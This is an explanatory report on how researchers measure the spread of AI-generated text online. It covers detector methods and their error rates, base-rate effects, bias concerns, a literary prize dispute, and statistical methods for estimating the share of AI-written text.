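# Measuring the spread of AI-generated text and code

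## What does it mean for a model's output to travel, and what can be measured?

Large language models are programs that produce text and computer code in reply to written instructions. Most people use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites figures showing that more than a billion people use one every week. Much of what the models write stays in the chat window, such as a recipe or an explanation that somebody reads once. But people also paste some of it into reviews, essays, web pages and encyclopedia articles, and programmers add some of it to shared code that strangers later run.

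Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have tried to measure how much AI-generated text and code exists outside the chat window. The public usually sees their results as a single percentage. That percentage depends on what researchers count as one item, how much help from a model makes an item count, and whether they include old material. As a result, two careful counts of the same collection can differ severalfold.

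### From the chat window to a reader

In an invented example, the owner of a bicycle shop asks a chatbot for a guide to replacing a chain, and the model writes six hundred words. The owner cuts a paragraph, corrects a part number, adds the shop's prices and posts the result on the shop's site. Another site copies the guide with light changes. A search engine ranks the copy above the original, and over the next year thousands of cyclists read one version or the other. A crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, stores both versions, and a developer later trains a new model on them.

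Nobody sees that whole journey. The provider, meaning the company that runs the model, has a record of the question and the answer, but it usually cannot see what happens after the owner copies the text. Anthropic now runs a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) over samples of conversations to label what each one produced. Anthropic (2026) reported that 93% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products yielded some definite output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). These labels do not show where a document went afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions, and it responded with a survey about users' work, which does not trace documents either. OpenAI publishes comparable statistics in *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers the topics and purposes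 of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The dataset leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Transcripts show only part of what a user does to an answer before publishing it. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, used a classifier to sort users by whether they used the output directly, asked for explanations, adapted it, criticized it or rejected it. Direct use means that the user appears to take the output with no follow-up questions or edits. Such a user may not have used the output at all, since a person who says thanks and leaves may have pasted the answer into a report or forgotten it. The scheme has a further category for conversations where the transcript does not make clear what the user did.

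Researchers have to track the document as well as the chat to see what users paste. *NIRVANA* (2026) tracked both for students who wrote essays with access to ChatGPT. Some students kept little or none of the model's text, some pasted it in and reworked it, and some relied almost entirely on an essay that ChatGPT had generated. Others wrote their own draft, asked ChatGPT to rewrite it and pasted the new version over the old. Anyone who saw only the finished essays would have had trouble telling these students from those who wrote nothing themselves.

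The editing stage can also shrink. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median blog-producing session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had one human prompt. The user may still revise the post afterwards, but Anthropic can't see those revisions.

Outside researchers can read the shop's page, the copy and sometimes the search ranking, but they cannot read the chat. WildChat is a partial exception because it gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to the anonymous collection of their transcripts. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses its largest public release, which runs from April 2023 to July 2025. People who agree to share their transcripts may not resemble other users, and the transcripts don't show what happens to the output after it leaves the chat.

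A provider can sometimes match its model's output to text published online. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to the Russia-origin network Rybar, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. In another case, they found a generated article on a Ghanaian news site, where somebody had removed the em-dashes and left the text garbled. However, OpenAI could not confirm how Rybar-linked material got from the chat to the accounts that posted it. These investigations covered only a few suspicious users, so they don't show how often output from ordinary use is published.

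### Prevalence, reach and amplification

Prevalence is the share of items in a defined collection that contain AI-generated or AI-edited material. If a journal receives 200 reviews and 30 contain text that a model wrote or revised, the prevalence is 15%. Reach is the number of people or systems that encounter the material after publication. Each of those 30 reviews might have four readers, while a popular web page might have four million.

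A count of prevalence weights the six Rybar tweets equally, but their view counts differed widely. According to X's statistics, the most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and the least-seen had 57. The accounts that posted them had over 600,000 followers and 827 followers, respectively. OpenAI thought follower counts were a more likely explanation for the gap than the fact that a model wrote the text.

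Amplification is the spread of an output beyond its first publication through copying, linking, ranking, quoting or reuse. In the bicycle case, the copied guide and its high search ranking are both amplification. Amplification often increases reach, but not always. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a generated post about US intelligence agencies that a cluster of probably fake accounts on X reposted. Most of the campaign's posts that OpenAI identified drew little or no observable engagement.

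Platforms and site owners hold most readership data, so outside researchers often need a proxy for it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the web domains linking to a domain. One can read it as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. In the paper's data, the most central tier, about 900 domains, held 4.2% of the eligible pages but 30.2% of the PageRank. A model-written page in that tier therefore adds much more to an exposure-weighted share of AI text than to an unweighted one. Real readers also arrive from search engines, social media and chatbots, so PageRank is a rough proxy at best.

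### Generated, edited, or somewhere between

AI-generated text is text that a model wrote wholly or mostly. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a model then revised. The bicycle guide was AI-generated, even though the owner corrected it. If the owner had written it and asked the chatbot to fix the spelling, it would have been AI-edited. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that editing made up almost a quarter of all use of M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant.

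The border between the categories is blurry and sometimes doesn't exist. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, a reader could in principle label every word as human or AI. That isn't possible when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, because the ideas are the person's and the wording is the model's. Thai and colleagues therefore treat editing as a matter of degree and train their detector to estimate how far a text has moved from its human original. In one of their examples, an instruction to fix any mistakes changed only spelling and grammar, while a request to make the text more descriptive kept the ideas but rewrote much of the wording.

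*MixDetect* (2026) measures the degree of AI editing by multiplying two factors: how much of the text the model edited and how heavily. Suppose a model lightly alters half the words in one essay, with an intensity of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and completely replaces a tenth of the words in another, with an intensity of 1. Both essays score 0.1 even though the edits are quite different, so the method also locates the edits word by word.

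*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that when models edited people's essays in response to expert feedback, the results differed greatly from both the original drafts and the edits people would have made to the same essays. Leaving AI-edited text out of a count can therefore hide a good deal of machine influence, but including it makes the total a poor guide to how much models wrote from scratch.

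### One collection, many percentages

Suppose a collection has ten websites with ten pages each. Every page has five paragraphs of 100 words, so the collection has 50,000 words.

- A model wrote everything on site 1.
- On each of sites 2 to 6, two pages contain one model-written paragraph among four human ones. People wrote the rest.
- People wrote all of sites 7 and 8, and a model then revised every page, changing ten words in each hundred.
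- People wrote sites 9 and 10 without any help.

Half of the 100 pages date from before ChatGPT and contain no AI text. In one month the collection gets 10,000 page views: 100 on site 1, 400 on the pages with a single model-written paragraph, 1,000 on the revised sites and 8,500 on pages written entirely by humans.

| What the share counts | AI-generated only | AI-generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
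| Words | 12% | 14% |
| Paragraphs | 12% | 32% |
| Pages with any such text | 20% | 40% |
| Pages with any such text, among those newer than ChatGPT | 40% | 80% |
| Sites with at least one such page | 60% | 80% |
| Sites that consist mostly of such text | 10% | 30% |
| Page views that land on a page with any such text | 5% | 15% |

All fourteen figures are correct. The model wrote 6,000 of the 50,000 words from scratch, and its revisions changed only 1,000 more. Those changes are spread over 100 further paragraphs, so including them sharply raises the share of paragraphs but hardly changes the share of words. Measuring by larger units, such as whole sites, can raise or lower the figure. The share of sites is high if any AI text is enough for a site to count, and low if the site must be mostly AI text.

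Published studies of the web differ in what they count and what they exclude. Visokay and colleagues count pages that contain text a model generated or revised. They exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which leaves 58% of the captures in the archive they use. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts whole sites, and only those whose informational prose is mostly machine-generated with little human input. A site where a model only polished text that people wrote does not count. The study also requires at least 15 pages of sufficiently long English prose to classify a site. Comparing the two studies' headline figures without these definitions would be misleading.

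The row for newer pages in the table reflects the difference between stock and flow. Stock is everything in a collection at a given date, and flow is what people added during a period. In the invented collection, the stock is 100 pages, 40% of which contain AI text, and the flow since ChatGPT is 50 pages, 80% of which contain AI text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found a similar difference in real data. The share of English-language pages with signs of AI authorship more than tripled when the analysis excluded pages older than ChatGPT.

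A rising share of AI text in the stock also doesn't by itself show that people are using models more. If another 100 pages join the invented collection and 80% of them contain AI text, the same rate as before, the share in the stock still climbs from 40% to 60%.

### Errors, and the routes to an estimate

Unlike the invented collection, real ones don't come with a perfect record of who wrote what, so many studies rely on a detector, a program that scores a text for signs that a language model wrote or edited it. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written items it flags, so if it flags 90 of 100 model-written essays, its sensitivity is 90%. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written items it flags, so if it flags 10 of 1,000 human essays, the rate is 1%. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, or 99% in this example.

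When most of the text is human, even a 1% false-positive rate can make a substantial share of a detector's flags wrong. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are mostly machine-generated. Among 1,000 sites from that web, a detector that catches every generated site flags 50 of them correctly. With a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags nine or ten of the other 950, so about one flag in six is wrong.

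Researchers can check for such errors with a negative control, which is material from before capable language models were in wide use. Nearly every flag on it must be a mistake. He and Govindan used sites archived in 2014, and their method wrongly labeled some of them, including one that hosts the Bible. Detectors tend to misclassify that text as a model's output because it is so common in training data. Pew Research Center's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in samples from 2021 and the first half of 2022, so some of the flags in its later samples are presumably errors too. A detector's error rate on old pages may not hold for new ones, so Visokay and colleagues let the error rates in their statistical model shift after the control period.

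Researchers can estimate the amount of AI-generated text or code in three broad ways. They can use a detector or a trained reader to judge each item, then count those judged to be AI-generated. They can estimate the AI-generated share of a whole collection from its overall statistics, without classifying individual items. They can also look for traces, such as metadata that names the tool used for a code change, or a published text that exactly matches one in a provider's logs. A trace can be strong evidence that a particular item is AI-generated, but much AI-generated material has no trace, so counting traces usually gives a minimum.

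## How do AI-text detectors work, and how often are they wrong?

Most detectors either measure how predictable a text is to a language model or learn from labeled examples of human and AI writing. Both kinds compute a score, and whoever runs the detector picks the cutoff for flagging a text. A stricter cutoff wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI ones. Error rates also depend on the kind of text tested, so a reported rate means little without both details.

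### Detection by predictability

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one, usually one of the more likely. A detector can run a finished text through a model to find how probable each of its tokens was, given the text before it. People choose improbable tokens more often than models do, so a text full of probable tokens is more likely to have been written by a model.

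Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number. If a text has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Predictable text has low perplexity. Suppose a language model assigns the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, the same as if the model had four equally likely options at every step.

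The subject of a text also affects its perplexity, which makes perplexity alone a poor detector. If somebody asks a chatbot for a sonnet about tax law for beekeepers, the answer will look improbable to a model that hasn't seen the request. Binoculars, a detector that Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. At each point in the text, it takes the tokens that one model predicts and measures how improbable they are, on average, according to the other. The result is the cross-perplexity. The Binoculars score is the ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity, with both on a logarithmic scale:

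score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

The score is the logarithm of a text's perplexity divided by the logarithm of its cross-perplexity. A text with a perplexity of 4 and a cross-perplexity of 8 scores 2/3. If a person's text on the same subject had a perplexity of 16 and the same cross-perplexity, it would score 4/3. A low score suggests that a model wrote the text. An unusual subject tends to raise both numbers, so it affects the score less than it affects perplexity alone.

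Binoculars is a zero-shot method, so it doesn't need to be trained on examples of AI writing or rebuilt for each new model. Its false alarms are typically human texts that are very predictable. Besides the Bible site, He and Govindan found that it wrongly flagged a Hewlett-Packard shopping site, where their software had failed to remove the standard disclaimers at the foot of each page.

### Detection by example

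To train a classifier, developers collect texts that people wrote and have language models generate or edit counterparts. They label each text and adjust the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. They then test it on texts it has not seen.

EditLens, from the detection company Pangram Labs, is a classifier trained on human writing paired with versions that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta generated or edited. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1 for the degree of AI involvement. Human text should score near 0, fully generated text near 1, and edited text somewhere between. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that there is a 60% chance that a model wrote the text, or that a model wrote 60% of the words. Cutoffs turn the score into a label such as human, AI-edited or AI-generated.

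Pangram Labs has released an open version of EditLens that anyone can run (called open Pangram below). It also sells access to stronger commercial detectors, including Pangram 4 and 4.1. GPTZero, a competitor, estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, then assigns the most likely label (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*).

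A classifier does best on material that resembles its training examples. Open Pangram scored almost perfectly on test texts from the same collection as its training data. When Visokay and colleagues left those texts out, the estimated share of fully AI-generated English texts that it identified fell from 90% to 73%.

### Results on benchmarks

Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on several benchmarks, which are collections of texts whose origin is known. RAID contains English texts in many genres from many models, mostly of the 2023 generation. A multilingual benchmark covers essays, news, peer reviews and social media, and its machine text is also 2023-era. A third, AITDNA, has 258 English essays and scientific texts that people wrote together with current models, plus 95 that people wrote without AI. In the median co-written text, the model produced 77% of the tokens.

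| Share of AI-involved texts flagged | Open Pangram | Binoculars | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID (AI-generated, English) | 72% | 73% | 87% |
| Multilingual benchmark (AI-generated, not English) | 36% | 15% | 71% |
| AITDNA (co-written, English) | 94% | 34% | 93% |

For the first two detectors, the researchers set cutoffs meant to flag 1% of human text. Pangram 4 used its own cutoff, and its figures for RAID and AITDNA are derived from the reported overlap between the texts it flagged and those open Pangram flagged. The sensitivity of both Binoculars and open Pangram varied with the texts tested. They did equally well on RAID, but open Pangram caught nearly three times as many co-written texts as Binoculars.

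He and Govindan cite RAID results in which a stricter cutoff reduced Binoculars' false-positive rate from 5% to 1% but raised the share of AI texts it missed from 20% to 27%.

The commercial detectors have done better in other tests. Jabarian and Imas independently audited Pangram in 2025 and reported high accuracy on their evaluation corpus, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026).

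General-purpose models can now also detect AI text from a written instruction. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave each model one document, with no web access or reference texts. They asked it to list the evidence with quotations and then estimate how much of the prose AI had produced. On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Among 9,687 human-written English texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

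Language models' ability to recognize AI-generated text is new. On a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, labeled the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents and Pangram 4.1 cost $376.

However, the near-zero false-positive rates come from unusually clean material. Desai and colleagues left out all non-English text, older web snippets with AI-written summaries attached, and other texts whose human authorship they doubted. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs. On a further 1,000 news articles, published after all the tested models were released, frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Nobody knows which classifications were correct, since newer models may have written some of the articles.

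Public benchmarks may also have been in the models' training data, but memorized answers probably explain little of the result. Accuracy on 200 stories published or generated after the detectors' training cutoffs was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

### Where errors increase

Short texts give a detector less evidence. On one dataset that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts with 256 tokens and 20% of those with 128. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, so it cannot classify most social media comments.

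The multilingual results in the table above show how much sensitivity can drop outside English. Pangram 4 found about twice as many of the non-English AI texts as open Pangram did, so the open model missed texts that were detectable. The benchmark does not cover French, Spanish or Japanese, among others, and its average can hide large differences between the languages it covers.

Inexpensive open detectors fail to identify text from the newest models, according to He and Govindan. They believe a proprietary detector would catch it, but at more than 300 times the cost. For the same reason, a detector's good score on RAID's 2023-era texts is little evidence that it can identify text from a 2026 model.

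Mixed authorship causes a different kind of error because people disagree about how such text should be labeled. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 older originals. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash improve each abstract's prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

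Those flags are correct if they mean that a model touched the wording, but wrong if they mean that it wrote the abstract from scratch. A university or journal that allows polishing would be accusing people who followed its rules if it treated the flags as proof of misconduct. When Karr and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6, the share of edited newer abstracts that Pangram flagged barely changed. The prompt asked for better prose with at least some changes, though, so these edits probably went further than a spelling check.

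Benchmarks differ on how much AI editing makes a text count as AI prose. In one that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edit changes a median of 2% of the words, but the text still counts. Pangram applies an AI-assisted label only once the editing passes a certain amount, so the researchers did not score it on edited texts.

Flag rates also vary by field. Pangram flagged 2% of the unedited chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 27% of the theology ones. Some of those authors may have used AI, so the gap could reflect real differences in AI use, detector errors, or both. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, but either explanation could account for that too.

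Finally, rewriting AI-generated text can sharply lower the chance of detection.

### Why a 1% cutoff gave 4.5% and 28.5%

A cutoff that gives 1% false positives on one set of human texts may not do so on another. Visokay and colleagues set their English cutoff to flag only 1% of human texts from the EditLens collection. They then ran the detectors on web pages archived before 2022, when nearly all text was human. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language.

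One possible explanation was that some of the old pages did contain early machine-generated text. To check, the researchers ran Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 of them. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly errors.

Page templates probably caused the false flags. A web page often includes menus, notices and other repeated fragments that an essay or news article in a benchmark does not. The false flags clustered on particular sites, as one would expect if something in a site's layout triggered the detector on page after page. The researchers also scored bilingual pages with the English cutoff, and the second language on such a page may come only from its menu or footer. Not every detector has trouble with bilingual pages, though. Binoculars flagged 2.8% of them and 3.0%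 of English-only pages.

Even among English-only pages, which detector did better depended on the page's length and domain. Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of the shortest pages and 1.3% of the longest. Open Pangram's error rate was highest on the longest pages, at 5.9%. It made fewer errors than Binoculars on .edu sites (2.2% against 4.9%) and more on .com sites (5.2% against 3.0%).

A low false-positive rate is also no use if the detector misses most AI text. According to the statistical model that Visokay and colleagues fitted to the web data, Binoculars flagged AI-written pages hardly more often than human ones. With the same detector, He and Govindan got much better results by filtering out pages with little prose and combining scores from 15 pages per site. Using 15 pages instead of one cut the share of machine-generated test sites they missed from about 15% to 1.5%. Combining scores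 works for a site whose pages share an author, but it can't make a verdict on a single page more reliable.

### How many flags are wrong?

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI text is, as well as on the detector's error rates. If P is the share of items that are AI-written, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are wrong = F × (1 − P) / [F × (1 − P) + S × P]

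With He and Govindan's figures (P = 5%, S = 100%, F = 1%), the formula gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.05), or 16%, which is the one flag in six mentioned earlier. The table lists the formula's results for some of the error rates above.

| Error rates used | Wrong flags if 5% of items are AI-written | Wrong flags if 25% are |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 100%, false positives 1% | 16% | 3% |
| Sensitivity 72%, false positives 1% (open Pangram, benchmarks) | 21% | 4% |
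| Sensitivity 72%, false positives 4.5% (open Pangram, English-only pages) | 54% | 16% |
| Sensitivity 72%, false positives 28.5% (open Pangram, bilingual pages) | 88% | 54% |
| Sensitivity 97%, false positives 0.01% (Gemini 4 Carbon, benchmarks) | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The web rows use the sensitivity measured in RAID, so they are only illustrative. Still, the same detector could be right about four flags in five on one collection and wrong about most of its flags on another. Researchers who need only the total share of AI text can correct for known error rates, but they still won't know which items were flagged by mistake.

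Small tests can't establish very low error rates either. Karr and colleagues' test produced no flags on 306 old abstracts, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. Desai and colleagues' test produced none on 9,687 human texts, which puts the upper limit near 0.03%, at least for text of that kind.

### Writers with English as a second language

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they discriminate against non-native English writers. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports a Stanford researcher's 2023 finding that many detectors consistently misclassified these writers' work as AI-generated. Methods that measure predictability are a likely cause, because a writer with a smaller vocabulary tends to use more common words, which lowers perplexity.

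That study predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most later studies of Pangram found no false positives on non-native writing. Isley and colleagues used GPTZero to analyze 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. The applications spanned six admissions cycles, the first three of which came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from those three cycles, and the researchers found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who took an English test.

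By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Given the results from earlier application cycles, bias against non-native prose probably doesn't explain the gap, and greater use of AI is a more likely explanation. However, applicants to a competitive graduate program write better English than many learners do, so GPTZero may still be biased against less proficient writers, and other detectors may be biased too.

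Non-native writers can also face more accusations even if a detector's error rate is the same for them as for native writers. If they more often ask a model to fix their English, a detector that is sensitive to editing will flag them more often, and an institution may treat the flag as proof that they did not do the work.

### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026, Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, *The Atlantic* suggested that the story was AI-generated. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that Pangram had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI.

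The Caine Prize opened a review. According to a statement on its *Press* page, it interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of the drafts. The review identified four Word documents and up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. It found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the trustees confirmed the award on November 11.

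*The Atlantic* defended its article by telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. This check is sensible because it uses the same kind of writing, but the sample is small. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would clear 25 human stories in a row more than a quarter of the time. Much larger benchmarks suggest that Pangram's real rate is far lower, so the flag was a reasonable ground for asking questions.

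A detector's score can't show whether a particular text was wrongly flagged. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000 will flag about a hundred in every million, and those hundred scores look just like the correct ones. Running the text through another version of Pangram would add little, since Visokay and colleagues found that detectors from the same company tend to miss the same AI texts. A careful reader can't reliably settle the question either. When Isley and colleagues showed admissions officers a roughly even mix of human and AI essays, GPTZero agreed with about two thirds of the officers' AI verdicts.

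The review instead examined how the story was produced, which no detector can measure. Las Vergnas illustrates the general point with two imaginary researchers. One lets a model construct an argument and accepts it unexamined, while the other develops and tests the same argument in a long exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and get identical wording. A detector must give the two texts the same score, even though the researchers did very different amounts of work. Drafts and chat logs are also incomplete records, as Las Vergnas acknowledges, but they provide evidence of how a text was produced, which is what a prize jury or a university has to judge.

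In 2026, the Commonwealth Foundation cleared the winner of its short story prize after similar accusations. The organizers of France's Prix Goncourt investigated a longlisted novel that year and dropped it, although its author denied using AI. The Caine Prize will require declarations about AI use from publishers and shortlisted writers for 2027, and it will publish a procedure for handling complaints.

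## How can a share be estimated when single verdicts are unreliable?

Estimating the share of AI-generated text in a collection is easier than judging a single text, such as a story entered for a prize, because researchers don't need to identify which texts are AI-generated. Some methods count the texts a detector flags and correct that count for the detector's error rates, while others don't classify individual texts. All of them need outside information, such as a detector's error rates, samples of AI text, or a forecast of how people would have written without AI. If that information is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, however large the collection.

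### Correcting a flag rate

A detector's flags consist of AI items that it caught and human items that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, after the researchers who published it in 1978. Suppose open Pangram flags 10% of a collection of English web pages. Given its false-positive rate of 4.5% on such pages and its sensitivity of 72% on RAID, the estimated share with AI text is (10 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or 8.1%. In a collection of 1,000 pages, that means 81 have AI text, and the detector catches 59 of them. It also flags 41 of the 919 human pages, for a total of 100 flags. About two fifths of the flags are wrong, but the detector also misses about 22 AI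 pages, which offsets about half of the false flags in the total.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| None (flag rate 10%, false positives 4.5%, sensitivity 72%) | 8.1% |
| Flag rate 5% | 0.7% |
| Flag rate 20% | 23.0% |
| False positives 1% | 12.7% |
| False positives 9% | 1.6% |
| Sensitivity 36% | 17.5% |
| Sensitivity 90% | 6.4% |

In this example, one more percentage point of false positives lowers the estimate by about 1.4 points, while one more point of sensitivity lowers it by only about 0.1. Sensitivity matters more when AI text is common. At a flag rate of 50%, the estimate is 67%. Reducing false positives to 1% would raise it only to 69%, but increasing sensitivity to 90% would lower it to 53%. Sensitivity is also harder to measure, because researchers can use old pages to measure false positives but have no equally good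 archive for sensitivity.

If the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. It uses the adjustment for a different task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review items were similar. In a calibration test, GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Across that range, the estimated share in the table above would fall from 12.7% to 1.6%. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers repeated their calculation 10,000 times with randomly redrawn papers and error rates, and used the spread of the results as their margin of error.

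Some studies simplify the formula. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies it to papers on the preprint server arXiv, taking the false-positive rate from papers of 2020 to 2022 and assuming that the detector misses no AI text. If the detector does miss some, the estimated share will be too low. In the example, this assumption would reduce the estimate from 8.1% to 5.8%.

### Comparing a collection with reference texts

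In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimate the AI share of a collection from its word frequencies. They took about 40,000 reviews that people wrote for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before ChatGPT existed. They then had a language model write reviews from the papers and the conference's review instructions. For each adjective, they measured the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contained it.

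These counts give the probability of any sentence's adjectives in human writing, P, and in AI writing, Q. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI ones, while "unclear" appears in 10% of human sentences and 2% of AI ones. For a sentence with "intricate" but not "unclear", P is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 and Q is 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098, so such a sentence is about eleven times as likely in AI writing as in human writing. That doesn't settle who wrote it, especially if humans wrote most sentences in the collection, but thousands of sentences together provide a lot of information about the AI share.

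Liang and colleagues treat the collection as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where α is the share of AI sentences. For sentences x₁ to xₙ, the log-likelihood of a given α is:

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

The estimate is the value of α that makes L(α) as large as possible, and therefore makes the observed sentences most probable.

With a single word, this gives the same formula as the error correction, because the word acts as a crude detector. Its frequency in human text is the false-positive rate, and its frequency in AI text is the sensitivity. If "intricate" appears in 2.8% of the new sentences, then α is (2.8 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 20%. Using many adjectives reduces the noise, but the calculation assumes that they occur independently, which is only roughly true.

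To test the method, the researchers mixed human and AI-generated reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% AI. Their estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference whose reviews they had not used to build the reference distributions. The best classifier they compared had errors of up to 6.2 points for ICLR and 11.2 for CoRL. On reviews written before ChatGPT, the method still estimated AI shares of 1.6% to 2.4%, so a result of that size is not evidence of AI use.

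The estimated share, α, includes substantial AI writing but is mostly unaffected by light editing. When ChatGPT corrected only typos and grammar in human reviews, α barely rose. When ChatGPT expanded a short outline into a full review, the method counted the result as AI text, even though the points came from a person.

The main weakness is Q, because nobody knows which models and prompts people used. Liang and colleagues got accurate results when they built Q with one prompt and tested it on text from another, but both prompts were their own. In the example with "intricate", suppose the word appears in only 5% of the AI sentences that reviewers submit, because they use another model or edit its output. The same 2.8% would then imply an AI share of 45% instead of 20%.

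Two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated the share at 35% and 18%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) attributes the gap to the choice of prompts and models. The higher estimate comes from *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024), which built its reference text by simulating ChatGPT's edits to abstracts. The paper acknowledges that more precise prompts could produce text more typical of ChatGPT than its simulations did. If real abstracts were like that, its estimate would be too high.

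### Counting excess words

Researchers can avoid having to create AI reference text by estimating how often a word would have appeared if ChatGPT had never existed. They fit a trend to each word's frequency in earlier years, extend it, and look for words that appear more often than the trend predicts.

Words can also become more common for other reasons. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) found that the excess words during the Covid pandemic were almost all related to its subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all the excess words were style words such as "delves", whose sudden rise no research topic explains.

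To turn an excess into a share, let q be the observed share of abstracts that contain a word, and p the share expected without AI. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI help, and m the share of those abstracts that contain the word. Then:

q = (1 − β)p + βm

β = (q − p) / (m − p)

This is the same formula again, except that nobody can observe m. But m cannot be more than 1, since a word can't appear in more than 100% of AI-assisted abstracts. Replacing m with 1 makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible, which gives a lower bound:

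β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

Holzwarth and colleagues calculate a lower bound from the word "these" in biomedical abstracts from December 2025. The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts that 33% of abstracts would contain the word, but 50% did. In a hundred abstracts, 33 would have contained "these" anyway, and AI editing added it to 17 of the other 67. Even if AI editing always inserted the word, a model must have edited at least 17 of those 67. The bound is therefore 0.17 / 0.67, which means authors used AI for at least 25% of the abstracts.

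AI editing doesn't always insert "these", so the true share is probably higher. If 80% of AI-assisted abstracts contained the word, β would be 0.17 / 0.47, or 36%.

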